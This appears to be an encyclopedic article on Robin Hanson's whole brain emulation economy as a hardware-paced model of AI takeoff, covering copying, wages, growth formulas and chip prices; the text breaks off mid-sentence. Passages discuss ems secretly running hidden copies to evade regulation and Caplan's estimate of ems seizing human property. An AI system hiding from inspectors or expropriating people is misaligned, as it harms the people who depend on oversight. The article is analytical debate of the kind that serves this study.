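# Whole brain emulation economies as a hardware-paced model of AI takeoff

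## What an emulation economy is and how it entered the takeoff debate

An emulation economy is a hypothetical economy in which computer models of particular human brains do most of the work. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has developed the idea since 1994, and it has become a standard worked example in debates about how fast an economy could grow once its workers are software. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) suggests that such an economy might double in size every few weeks. Its speed would depend mostly on how many computers there are, how fast their price falls and how quickly factories can make more of them, and would not require any machine to be cleverer than a person.

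### Copying a brain without understanding it

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe it this way in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Hanson calls such a model an "em", or in his older texts an "upload" or "bot".

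*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares designing an AI to rewriting an old program from scratch for a new machine, and emulating a brain to porting the program by translating its code piece by piece. Rewriting takes a good grasp of what the program does and how, but a programmer can port software without understanding it, provided they understand the language it was written in. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of small units such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Given a rule for how each unit responds to its neighbours, and a record of every unit and connection in a lawyer's brain, engineers could emulate the lawyer's brain without any theory of legal reasoning.

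The comparison makes emulation look a little easier than it is, because programming languages come with manuals, whereas neuroscientists have to work out the brain's rules by experiment. Sandberg and Bostrom deny that emulation requires understanding the whole system, but they concede that it requires some understanding of function, since researchers must know which data matter and be able to tell whether a model works.

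An em requires a scan, a model of the brain's small units, and enough hardware to run the result. The scan has to capture the wiring of an entire brain, and the consensus at the 2007 workshop behind the Oxford roadmap was that this would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Today's methods for mapping tissue at that resolution destroy it. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into ultrathin slices and image them, usually with an electron microscope.

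For every relevant type of unit, the model has to specify which signals come out when certain signals go in. This assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that somewhere between the atom and the whole brain there is a level of detail below which finer workings no longer affect behaviour in any way that matters. Hanson argued in 1994 that a good enough model should exist, because ordinary physics is local and brain states survive small disturbances. Sandberg and Bostrom more cautiously list scale separation as an assumption and accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible without it. Their framing is better because the brain's tolerance of small disturbances makes a cut-off plausible but does not locate it, and the amount of computation required depends heavily on where it lies.

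The computer must hold the whole model in memory and update it at a useful speed. Hanson's essay used 10^15 instructions per second as an illustrative figure for running a brain at its normal pace. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he expected computers and scanners to be good enough within a few decades but thought models of neuron parts might well take longer.

"Emulation" is a stricter term than "simulation", and the difference matters when comparing ems with other kinds of AI. Suppose a brain's state x changes according to a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the inputs. In Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition, a second system simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if its internal rule is also f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. They relax this definition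 for real brains, which are noisy and probably chaotic, so that an em need only behave within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An em would either have the memory or report that it had none.

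The economic argument requires only that an em can do the original person's job, so this section leaves open whether an em would be conscious or would be the same person as the original.

In this scenario, a mind can be stored as a file, and anyone with the file and a spare computer can make another worker who is already trained. The workforce then grows with the stock of computers.

### Takeoff and what sets its pace

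*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming the economy or far exceeding humans. Most of the debate is about how long it would last, and guesses have ranged from days to decades.

Economists measure such speeds by *doubling time*, the time a growing quantity takes to double. It equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the continuous growth rate. Hanson first put the scenario into equations in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. The paper starts from a world economy that grows by 4.3 per cent a year and so doubles every 16 years. With machine workers, growth in its example reaches 45 per cent a year, and the economy doubles about every 18 months. An economy that doubled every month would grow roughly four-thousandfold in a year.

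*Price-performance* is the amount of computation that a given sum of money buys. Hanson assumes in that paper that the price of computing halves every two years, so price-performance doubles every two years. In his model, nobody builds machine workers until computers are cheap enough to make them a worthwhile investment, even if the design already exists. After that, each further fall in the price of computing makes the next worker cheaper.

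On the *hardware-limited view*, usually associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, the supply and price of computing set the pace of AI progress and of takeoff. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) reconstructs the reasoning of Moravec and others: processing power beyond that of the human brain will become cheap within several decades, the software for human-level AI will probably follow within two decades of that, and so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. The step from cheap hardware to software is weak, because people could have fast enough computers without knowing how to write the software.

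The *insight-limited view*, also called software-limited, is that missing ideas or software limit the pace of AI progress, which can therefore jump when someone finds them. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, gave a reason to take this view seriously. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. He suggested that the necessary inventions come one after another and that extra staff do not speed them up much, so 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote that most AI researchers of the day suspected software was the bottleneck.

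The two views imply different takeoffs. If hardware is the limit, Sandberg reasoned, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its builders can afford. Little will be left for extra copies, and growth will have to wait for more machines. If insight is the limit, computers will keep improving while the key idea is missing, and whoever finds it can immediately run many copies of the AI, or very fast ones. Sandberg called this surplus computing power a "hardware overhang".

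Hanson's scenario is only partly hardware-limited. His 1994 essay supposes that computers will match the brain's raw power well before anyone can program them to think, and it offers emulation as a way around the missing insight. Once one em works, making more requires more computers but no further discoveries about the mind. Hardware therefore sets the pace of takeoff in this scenario, but does not necessarily determine when it begins. Sandberg saw that this creates a complication, because if neuroscience is the last piece to arrive, ems could start with a hardware overhang of their own.

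### From a 1994 essay to a 2016 book

Hanson published *If Uploads Come First* in the magazine *Extropy* in March 1994. Nine years in AI research had left him with the impression that designing intelligence was among the hardest tasks people face. Most of the essay concerns wages, values and politics, and it gives no figure for economic growth. But Hanson already linked the em population to industry, writing that the number of ems could grow "as fast as factories could generate new upload brains and bodies" if someone paid the factories.

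Four years later, on 30 September 1998, Hanson (1998) told the Extropians mailing list in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* that he had finally done some formal analysis. He had added machines that could replace human labour, whether ems or other AI, to a standard economic growth model. He found that growth rates could easily rise tenfold or more, while wages could fall as fast as computer prices. Yudkowsky (1998), who would become his main opponent on the subject, replied the next day, setting aside his own objections and recommending someone else's. The 2001 revision is titled *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*.

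Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap defined whole brain emulation and listed the engineering problems it posed. Hanson, who had attended the workshop behind the roadmap, compared the scenario with economic history in his own *IEEE Spectrum* article that year. World output doubled about every 900 years under farming and now doubles about every 15 years, roughly 60 times faster. The earlier shift from hunting to farming had sped up growth about 250 times. Another jump of similar size, he wrote, would reduce the doubling time to between a week and a month. Applying his factors to the current 15 years gives about three weeks to three months, and two past jumps are a weak basis for predicting another.

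More importantly, Hanson argued in that article that very fast growth would only require machines that matched people at most important mental tasks, because producers could make them faster than parents and schools can raise workers, and at a cost that kept falling with the price of computing. In his account, growth did not depend on how quickly machines became more intelligent. Much of the writing on takeoff at the time instead described an AI that redesigns itself, becomes better at redesign and so improves faster.

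That disagreement was the subject of a long exchange on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later collected as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" was their word for very rapid self-improvement of this kind. Hanson brought up ems as the AI scenario he understood best, and Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, answered that ems could themselves take off abruptly by improving the software they ran on. Shulman and Sandberg discussed the question of hardware versus software at a philosophy and computing conference in Munich in October 2010. From then on, the em scenario was an established part of the discussion, as the case in which hardware might keep takeoff gradual.

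In *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018), Hanson assumes that ems are cheap to make and works out what their cities, firms, wages and friendships would be like. Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, a review for *Futures*, identified the book's core method as applying present-day social science to this future. Only one of the book's many chapters is about growth, but it is the one that matters most for takeoff.

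The book also assumes that ems will arrive before other kinds of AI reach human-level ability. Going by the progress he saw in those other kinds, Hanson expected them to be less than halfway there when ems arrived, which would leave a substantial era of high demand for em labour. That order now looks reversed. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the largest piece of one mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, or less than a millionth of the whole. A Stanford initiative announced in November 2026 aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported that scientists had yet to collect the data, which they planned to do over five years, and that doubts about its feasibility remained. Meanwhile, developers have built today's powerful AI systems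 by training them on data, without using brain scans.

The scenario, then, has aged badly as a forecast of which machines will do the work. The reason to study it now is its account of the pace of takeoff, which relies only on ems being able to do most human jobs, being exactly copyable, and needing more computers to run in greater numbers.

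## How copying ties the workforce to the stock of computers

An employer who wants another experienced lawyer today has to wait for someone to grow up, study and practise, or hire one from another firm. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson considers what would happen if the lawyer could be copied. Technicians would read out the state of an em's brain and write it into a second computer while the first kept running. The two minds would be identical at first, then diverge as their experiences differed. The copy would already know contract law and could start work at once. Hanson concluded that the main limits on the number of such workers would be economic and political, namely who would pay for a copy and who would try to stop it.

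### From one lawyer to a whole profession

Hanson imagines an em who practises contract law and does not care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson supposes that she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living.

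If the going wage is well above that minimum, the copy does not need a gift. It can borrow the price of its computer and body, repay the loan from its earnings, and still find life worthwhile. Hanson adds that the lender and the copy might share the risk, which would make the deal more like a joint investment.

The same reasoning applies to later copies. Each adds a contract lawyer to the market and lowers the wage a little, and copying stops only when the wage reaches the lowest level that any such em will accept. Other lawyers may refuse to work for so little, but that does not keep the wage up, because copies of the willing em can take the work. Many existing lawyers would lose their jobs even as the total number of lawyers rose, and a large share of the profession would be copies of one person.

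A trade in which no em has experience is only a little safer. If its wage exceeds an em's minimum plus the cost of learning the job, lenders have a reason to fund copies who will learn it. An employer can also train one em and copy it many times, which spreads the cost of training as software firms spread the cost of writing a program. However, Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early ems would lack ordinary bodies. He also thought that large families of near-identical ems might do badly in trades where creativity matters, and that new ems would need time to learn from colleagues who would mostly be human at first.

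An em's wage cannot stay below the cost of the computer it runs on. The wage might stop falling well above that cost if no capable em would work for less, but Hanson expected this resistance to erode. The ems who accepted the lowest pay would be copied most, and investors would look for people willing to accept low pay because they would be the most likely to repay their loans. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that by the time 1,000 scanned people were competing for jobs and engineers had found 1,000 useful tweaks to em minds, almost all wages would be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

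This result does not depend on scanning brains. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work, and finds that wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing needed to reproduce what a person does. Labour's share of income falls to zero in his model, whereas Hanson expects wages' share to rise. They probably differ mostly because Hanson counts what ems earn as wages.

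### The hardware budget

If all ems run at the same speed, the number of them that a stock of computers can support follows from an identity:

copies × speed × computation per mind at human speed = total hardware in use

The essay's figure for running one mind at human speed is 10^15 instructions per second. If the world's computers could together run 10^18 instructions per second, they could support 1,000 copies at human speed, ten copies at 100 times human speed, or one copy at 1,000 times human speed. Each option yields 1,000 years of thinking per calendar year. Getting more would require adding hardware or finding a way to run a mind on less computation.

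Faster minds therefore cost more, but over a very wide range of speeds they cost no more per thought. The brain uses many slow parts at once, and electronics could run them much faster. *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, compares nerve fibres, which carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, with circuit boards, where signals travel at about half the speed of light. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch about 10 billion times faster. If a program needed 10,000 such switching cycles to work out whether one neuron fires, an em could run about a million times faster than a person. Beyond some such speed, Hanson wrote on his blog Overcoming Bias, each further 1 per cent of speed would add more than 1 per cent to the cost, until no amount of money could buy more speed.

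The identity covers computation but not memory, and an em needs its full memory however slowly it runs. The essay assumed 10^15 bits of fast memory per brain, so 1,000 copies at human speed would need 1,000 times as much memory as one copy at 1,000 times human speed. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that slowing an em down saves money only until memory becomes the main expense. Hanson's middle estimate of the slowest worthwhile speed was one ten-billionth of human speed.

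Extra speed is wasted on work that has to wait for something physical. Human limbs take a fraction of a second to swing, and human reaction times are about as long. Hanson argues that faster reactions would help only occasionally and would take too many resources. An em operating a human-sized body would therefore gain little from thinking much faster than a person. If a concrete test takes 28 days, an em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience the wait as nearly 77 years, and its employer would do better to switch it off until the result came in.

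Running an em faster is worth the extra hardware when thinking causes the delay, as in a race between rival projects or a negotiation in which one side wants to out-think the other. Speed also helps in design and management, where one very fast mind may coordinate the parts of a job better than several slower ones. In his book, Hanson estimates that the typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed. He also argues that speed alone should not do much for economic growth, which is consistent with the hardware tradeoff, since each such em uses hardware that could have run 1,000 ems at human speed.

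### The wage floor in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and that one copy at human speed costs $10,000 a year to run, half for renting hardware and half for power and cooling. (In his book, Hanson expects these two costs to be about equal.) After running costs, the first copy has $90,000 left to repay its loan and spend as it likes. Once competition has cut the wage to $50,000, a new copy has $40,000 left. Lenders keep funding copies until the wage approaches $10,000 plus a share of training costs and whatever extra the least demanding em insists on. Running a copy at double speed costs $20,000 a year, but it does twice as much work, so each piece of work costs the same.

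If better machines do the same computation for half the rent and half the power, the floor drops to $5,000, and every lawyer, em or human, has to compete with that. A firm with $1 billion to spend can then hire 200,000 copies, up from 100,000 at the old floor. If the rent halves but the power bill stays the same, the floor drops only to $7,500. Cheaper computing lowers wages and enlarges the workforce at the same time, an effect that Hanson's formal growth model builds on.

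The stock of computers limits the number of ems, but the workforce may stop growing before it reaches that limit. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out that when workers multiply much faster than railways and other physical capital, each additional worker contributes less. The workforce stays at the limit only while another copy's work is worth at least the $10,000 it costs, because below that nobody has a reason to buy hardware for it.

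### Consent, law and demand

Most people would surely refuse to let anyone copy them on these terms. Hanson agrees, but replies that a few willing people are enough. The argument does need more than one, because a single family of copies could limit its own numbers and charge well above cost. Hanson himself expected some families to do this to recover what they had spent on training. He assumes in his book that ems "have not organized to avoid competing with each other", in a passage quoted on Econlib by the economist Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason. If one family monopolized law, for example, there would be fewer lawyers than the available computers could run, and their wages would stay high. Since 1,000 competitors is a tiny number among billions of people, this looks like a problem only for the first few years.

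Legal limits are a more serious obstacle. In 2006 Hanson argued about them by email with the bioethicist James Hughes, who had attacked the 1994 essay in a book. Hughes thought limits on copying would make perfect sense. He also wanted labour laws for ems, such as a rule that every em must spend at least 30 per cent of its processing time on its own enrichment.

Hanson answered with an example in which hardware for one em costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. An em called John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. If he obeys the law, they cost him $1,000,000 a year. If he secretly runs 10,000 copies of himself, they cost $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers, and his copies are unlikely to report him. To catch him, inspectors might have to check every computer that could run ems efficiently, and they would have to do so in every country,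 because otherwise the work would move to one without the rule. Hanson doubted that regulation could hold wages at more than ten times their unregulated level. Hughes, who favoured global governance, agreed that enforcement would require it and expected technology to make enforcement cheaper.

The case of John Smith assumes that hardware is already extremely cheap. While a copy still costs thousands of dollars a year, the machines for 10,000 copies would be a large investment and much harder to hide. Regulation is therefore most likely to work at the beginning, when it could also do the most to slow a takeoff. Hanson argues in his essay that computers would keep improving during any delay, making the transition more sudden when it came. If politicians had to act, he wanted them to tax ems and compensate the losers instead of banning copies.

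Demand is another possible limit. Bill Woolsey, commenting on Caplan's 2016 review of the book on Econlib, asked what all these ems would be producing, and why. Hanson replied in the comments that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication. This explains where the output could go, but not why anyone would keep paying for more of it. The 1994 essay gives selection as the reason. Ems who invest for the highest long-term return, including in further copies, end up with most of the wealth, while those who spend on luxuries or copy themselves for fun fall behind. Human owners would not face such rapid selection, so in the early years demand would depend heavily on how much they chose to reinvest.

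### Caplan's docile workers

Caplan had few objections to the wage argument but many to the society Hanson predicted from it. In his review, he asked why employers would copy anyone except the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He also asked why owners would not threaten ems with pain. He argued that employers today rarely do so because their workers would quit, which an em might be unable to do. In a second post on Econlib (2016), he cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly under threat of death.

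Caplan later set out the reasoning. He argued that most people and their legal systems would not see ems as human. Elsewhere on Econlib (2016), he predicted that people would treat ems worse than animals and more like video game characters. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy and the conditions in which the copies woke up. In his view, apart from morality and law, owners have reason to treat workers well only because they do not know what each worker can do, and they could find out by copying the workers. An owner could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and punish any other copy that fell short. Because owners would also select for docility, Caplan saw little risk of organised revolt.

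In *Caplan on Age of Em*, his first full reply, posted on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, and that threats of pain do not motivate these people. He then reviewed the economics of slavery in *The Future of Slavery*. He found that even where slavery was common, slaves were usually a minority. In the Roman Empire, they were about 10 per cent of the population. Today they are about 0.3 per cent of the world's population, mostly in debt bondage. Harsh control suited simple work that an overseer could watch, such as picking cotton.

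*Oarsman Pay Parable* applies the point to Caplan's test. Running a few dozen copies shows an owner what an em can do in general, but not what a particular copy noticed on a particular day, and complex jobs depend on workers using such knowledge well. Resentful workers can also do damage that is hard to detect. Hanson looked for research showing that robot-like or tortured workers were the most productive in modern jobs and found none.

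Hanson has the better case on incentives, at least for work that needs judgement, although, as Caplan objected, much of his evidence comes from workers who are free to quit. His account of how ems would come to be free is weaker. In *Caplan Debate Status* he argues that the earliest scans would destroy the brain, so the people scanned would either expect decent treatment or have to be killed against their will. That protects the first ems more than their later copies. Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of one productive slave could fill an entire slave sector, much as copies of one willing lawyer could fill a profession. His remaining argument is that owning a worker adds little profit when wages barely exceed the cost of hardware.

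The dispute matters less to the pace of takeoff than its intensity suggests. A slave owner, like a lender, would make another copy whenever its work was worth more than the hardware it needed, and under slavery no one would have to consent. Caplan's version would change how much work each computer yields and, if ems can feel, how terrible their lives are, though he doubts they would be conscious.

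### What biological humans would live on

No human could live in a rich country on the $5,000 wage in the earlier example, let alone the $1 wage in Hanson's. In a talk on the book, Hanson said that humans would have to retire all at once and live on what they own. They would start out owning all the capital, including the land, firms and computers. Their share of the world's wealth would fall as ems accumulated property, but their total wealth would rise fast along with the economy. Caplan had summed up this point of agreement with Hanson on Econlib (2011) as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon argued that larger populations make people richer, while Thomas Malthus expected population growth to keep wages near subsistence.

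That describes humans as a group, but many people own little besides their ability to work. Hanson said in the talk that those who had not arranged insurance or some form of sharing beforehand would run out of money and starve. Since 1994 he has advised people to diversify, for example by buying shares and property or by selling a fraction of their future wages. People without savings can do little of this alone, which is why Hughes wanted a basic income. Hanson was less keen on redistribution. He pointed out that if each copy is counted separately, a tax on ems would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

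Owners also need ems to respect their property. Hanson compares humans to today's retirees, whom nobody kills for their savings, partly because doing so would threaten institutions everyone relies on. Caplan objected that fast ems would live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the risk per human year would be around 40 per cent, which implies about 100 generations a year. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow an em era of only a year or two.

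Caplan made up the 0.5 per cent, and his calculation treats each generation's decision as independent of the last. But his underlying point still holds. If laws and loyalties change at the speed of the ems, a settlement that would last centuries among humans might end within months. Hanson's 1994 essay recommended full integration as the best way to keep the peace, because violence is more common between groups that live apart. Yet in *The Age of Em* humans live far from the em cities, which is more dangerous by his own reasoning.

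## Growth paced by the falling price of computers

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson worked out how the falling cost of machine workers would affect economic growth. He started from the Solow-Swan model, the standard economic model of long-run growth.

Hanson also wanted the model to fit the past. Economists have known since at least 1821, when David Ricardo wrote about machinery, that machines able to replace workers could change wages drastically. Yet machines have so far mostly raised wages, because they made workers more productive. AI researchers compared workers to horses, which pulled carriages for a long time before cars replaced them. A useful model had to produce both the stage in which machines raise wages and the later stage in which they replace workers.

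### Machine workers in a standard growth model

In the simplest version, the economy's output Y depends on technology and three inputs:

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ

L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories, roads and people's education. A is the general level of technology. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.25 per cent. When workers earn what one more worker would add to output, α is also labour's share of total income, so economists call the exponents "shares".

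Hanson's main change is to split labour into human workers H and machine workers U, so that L = H + U. A machine worker replaces a person, whereas an ordinary computer makes people more productive. Both consist of the same hardware and cost the same amount, P, per unit. The economy consumes part of its output, C, and invests the rest:

Y = C + K′ + P·(M′ + U′)

Here K′, M′ and U′ are the yearly additions to each stock.

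The three shares add up to less than one, so doubling labour, computers and other capital less than doubles output. One interpretation is that the economy also needs an input in fixed supply. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) restates the model in a simpler form, with land as that input.

### When a machine worker is worth buying

An investor who buys a computer gives up the interest the money could have earned elsewhere. The computer also loses value as the price of new ones falls. To be worth buying, it has to earn enough each year to cover both:

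required earnings = P·(I − g_P)

I is the interest rate and g_P is the growth rate of computer prices, which is negative when prices fall. If prices halve every two years, g_P is about −35 per cent a year.

Suppose a computer that can replace a lawyer on $100,000 a year costs $1 million, and interest is 10 per cent. If computer prices were steady, the machine would have to earn $100,000 a year to cover the interest, so it would just be worth buying. If prices halve every two years, it has to earn about $447,000 a year, because it must also cover its own loss of value. An investor will therefore wait until the price drops to about $224,000, which takes a little over four years. If prices fell faster, computers would reach any given price sooner, but investors would also wait for a lower price before buying.

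Until that point, there are no machine workers, and human wages rise with output per person. Afterwards, investors can use each new unit of hardware either as a worker or as an ordinary computer, and they will put money into whichever use earns more until both earn the same. The wage for any work a machine can do therefore equals P·(I − g_P). If I and g_P are steady, this wage falls at the same rate as the price of computers. The lawyer's wage of $100,000 falls to $50,000 after two years and about $3,100 after ten.

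### The growth formula

The growth rate of output, g, is the growth rate of technology plus the growth rates of the inputs, each multiplied by its share:

g = g_A + α·g_L + β·g_K + γ·g_M

Hanson assumes a constant interest rate and steady output growth. Ordinary capital must then earn a constant return, which requires it to grow as fast as output, so g_K = g. Each computer needs to earn less as computer prices fall, so investors add computers faster than output grows, and g_M = g − g_P.

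Before machine workers appear, labour grows at the same rate as the human population, g_H. Once they supply nearly all labour, it grows like any other stock of computers, so g_L = g − g_P. Substituting these rates and solving for g gives one formula that fits both periods:

g = (g_A + α̃·g_H − γ̃·g_P) / (1 − β − γ̃)

In this formula, α̃ is the share of output that goes to human labour and γ̃ is the share that goes to computers of either kind. At first, α̃ = α and γ̃ = γ. After machines take over human work, α̃ = 0 and γ̃ = α + γ. Labour's entire share then goes to computers, which get cheaper every year, rather than to a slowly growing population.

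Hanson's main example uses α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. In this example, the human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, technology improves by 1 per cent a year, and computer prices halve every two years.

Before: (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 0.043

After: (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 0.45

Economic growth rises from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year, and the doubling time of output falls from 16 years to 18 months. The 45 per cent is a continuous rate, so output rises by about 57 per cent over a full year. The number of machine workers grows faster, at a continuous rate of about 80 per cent, so output per worker halves every two years.

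Hanson called these values conservative. If all three shares are 20 per cent larger, and technology improves more slowly so that growth before machine labour stays about the same, the new doubling time is less than six months. This is because the formula divides by one minus the sum of the shares, and the larger shares add up to 0.924, which reduces the divisor from 0.23 to 0.076. If the shares added up to one, the formula would divide by zero. Trammell and Korinek point out that without land, growth in their version keeps accelerating and never settles at a steady rate. If land is hard to replace with other inputs, it eventually becomes the bottleneck and its owners receive almost all income. The results therefore depend heavily on how much the economy relies on things in fixed supply, and Hanson's example gives little reason to set that share at 23 per cent.

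He expected readers to find such growth hard to believe, so he cited his own extrapolation of economic history. Its median prediction was a shift to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025, which was also roughly when computers as powerful as a brain would become cheap if the price trends of the 1990s continued. That date has passed without such a shift in growth.

### How much of the growth comes from cheaper computers

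Changing only the price trend shows what drives the result.

| Price of computing | Growth without machine labour | Growth with machine labour | Doubling time with machine labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Halves every four years | 3.6% | 25% | 2.8 years |
| Halves every two years | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |

If computers never got cheaper, an economy that could copy its best lawyers without limit would still take 16 years to double. Investors stop buying computers once another copy would earn less than its hardware costs, and they start again only when technology improves or computer prices fall. In the case with 45 per cent growth, falling computer prices account for about 41 percentage points and general technology for the other four.

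Cheaper computers add little to growth without machine labour, however. When only 2 per cent of output goes to computers, halving their price every two years adds 1.4 percentage points to growth. When computers can also do workers' jobs, their share rises to 27 per cent and growth becomes about 28 times as sensitive to their price. Nearly all the speed-up then comes from cheaper computers.

The calculation treats the whole cost of a machine worker as hardware. In a later version, Hanson separates hardware from software and assumes that software gets cheaper no faster than ordinary capital. If software received half of the machines' share, long-run growth would be about 25 per cent instead of 45, the same rate as if hardware prices halved every four years. Software costs matter less for ems than for programs that engineers must write for each job, since one scan can serve any number of copies.

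### What has happened to chip prices

Most AI now runs on specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units, or GPUs. To measure their price-performance, Epoch AI divided the rated computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, the performance a dollar bought rose by about 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. With this rate and his other values unchanged, Hanson's formula gives economic growth of about 51 per cent a year, with the economy doubling every 16 months. The trend's 90 per cent confidence interval, 36 to 66 per cent a year, corresponds to economic doubling times of about 21 to 13 months.

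An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that GPU performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning. Hanson's guess of two years, based on the computers of the 1990s, has held up well.

These figures measure only arithmetic, but an em also needs memory. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examined chips released from the mid-2000s to 2025. It found that 16-bit arithmetic per dollar improved by 40.8 per cent a year, almost exactly Hanson's rate. Memory bandwidth per dollar, the speed at which data moves between a chip and its memory for a given price, improved by only 4.6 to 7.8 per cent a year, and memory capacity per dollar by 9 to 11.4 per cent.

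An em would have to read and update the state of an entire brain repeatedly, so bandwidth could easily be its main expense. If P followed the price of bandwidth, Hanson's formula would give growth of 10 to 13 per cent a year and a doubling time of five to seven years. Growth would still be extraordinary, but the takeoff would be much slower. Chip makers designed these products for customers who mostly wanted arithmetic, and a large market for ems would give them a reason to make bandwidth cheaper. Even so, the choice of price changes the answer far more than the difference between 1.7 and two years does.

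Electricity looks like less of a problem, even though power and cooling are a large part of an em's running costs. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that performance per watt has improved faster than performance per dollar. If electricity prices held steady, the power bill for a given amount of computation would fall at least as fast as the cost of chips.

Price-performance has also risen much less steadily in recent years than in a formula. According to Epoch AI, it rose at only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Rated speed is also an imperfect measure of useful work. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

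### Jobs kept for people

Some customers may always want a human to serve them, perhaps for the status it brings. If human labour in such jobs still receives 5 per cent of output, α̃ falls from 0.25 to 0.05 rather than to zero. The economy then grows by about 31 per cent a year and doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. If machines took over only half of labour's original share, growth would still be about 17 per cent a year, and the economy would double every four years.

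The reserved jobs affect wages far more than they affect growth. If human labour keeps a constant share of output, its total earnings grow as fast as the economy, and in the 5 per cent case the average wage rises by almost 30 per cent a year. Without reserved jobs, the economy grows at a fairly similar rate, but wages fall by half every two years.

### Learning by doing

So far, technology and computer prices have improved at fixed rates, however fast the economy grows. Hanson also tries the opposite assumption, that they improve with experience. Technology A rises with all the output produced so far, raised to a power φ, and the price of computers falls with the accumulated use of computers, raised to a power ψ. A larger economy gains experience faster, which makes it grow faster again. The formula becomes:

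g = α̃·g_H / (1 − β − φ − γ̃/(1 − ψ))

Hanson chooses φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89, which reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time with 1 per cent technology growth and computer prices that halve every two years.

Small changes in the human share now have large effects. If it falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. With fixed rates of progress, the same change shortens the doubling time only to 14 years. If the human share falls to 0.24, the formula's denominator becomes negative. This means that no steady growth rate exists and growth accelerates continually, not that the economy shrinks.

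In this version, a one-point shift in labour's share is enough to produce a runaway economy long before machines do most jobs, which is hard to take literally. The chosen values attribute all past progress in technology and computer prices to accumulated experience, and none to scientific discoveries that would have come anyway. If experience mattered less, growth would run away only at a higher level of automation. Hanson used fixed rates in the rest of the paper so that nobody could blame his results on an unusual assumption. But this version shows that the 18-month figure is not an upper limit, even within his framework.

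### Why wages rise before they fall

In the simplest version, machines become competitive in every human job at once. Hanson then makes the change gradual by lining up jobs from 0 to 1, according to how much more productive a person is than a unit of computer hardware. He writes this advantage as a(θ) for job θ. Output depends on all the jobs together:

ln Y = ln A + β·ln K + ρ·∫ ln f(θ) dθ

Here f(θ) is the amount of work done in job θ, and ρ is the share of output that goes to all jobs combined. Doing one job better makes the others more valuable, so a computer that replaces one worker still helps the other workers.

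Employers use computers wherever they are cheaper. At any time there is therefore a border, b, with computers doing every job below it and people every job above it. As computers get cheaper, b rises. In the border job, a person and the hardware that could replace them are equally good value, which ties the two together:

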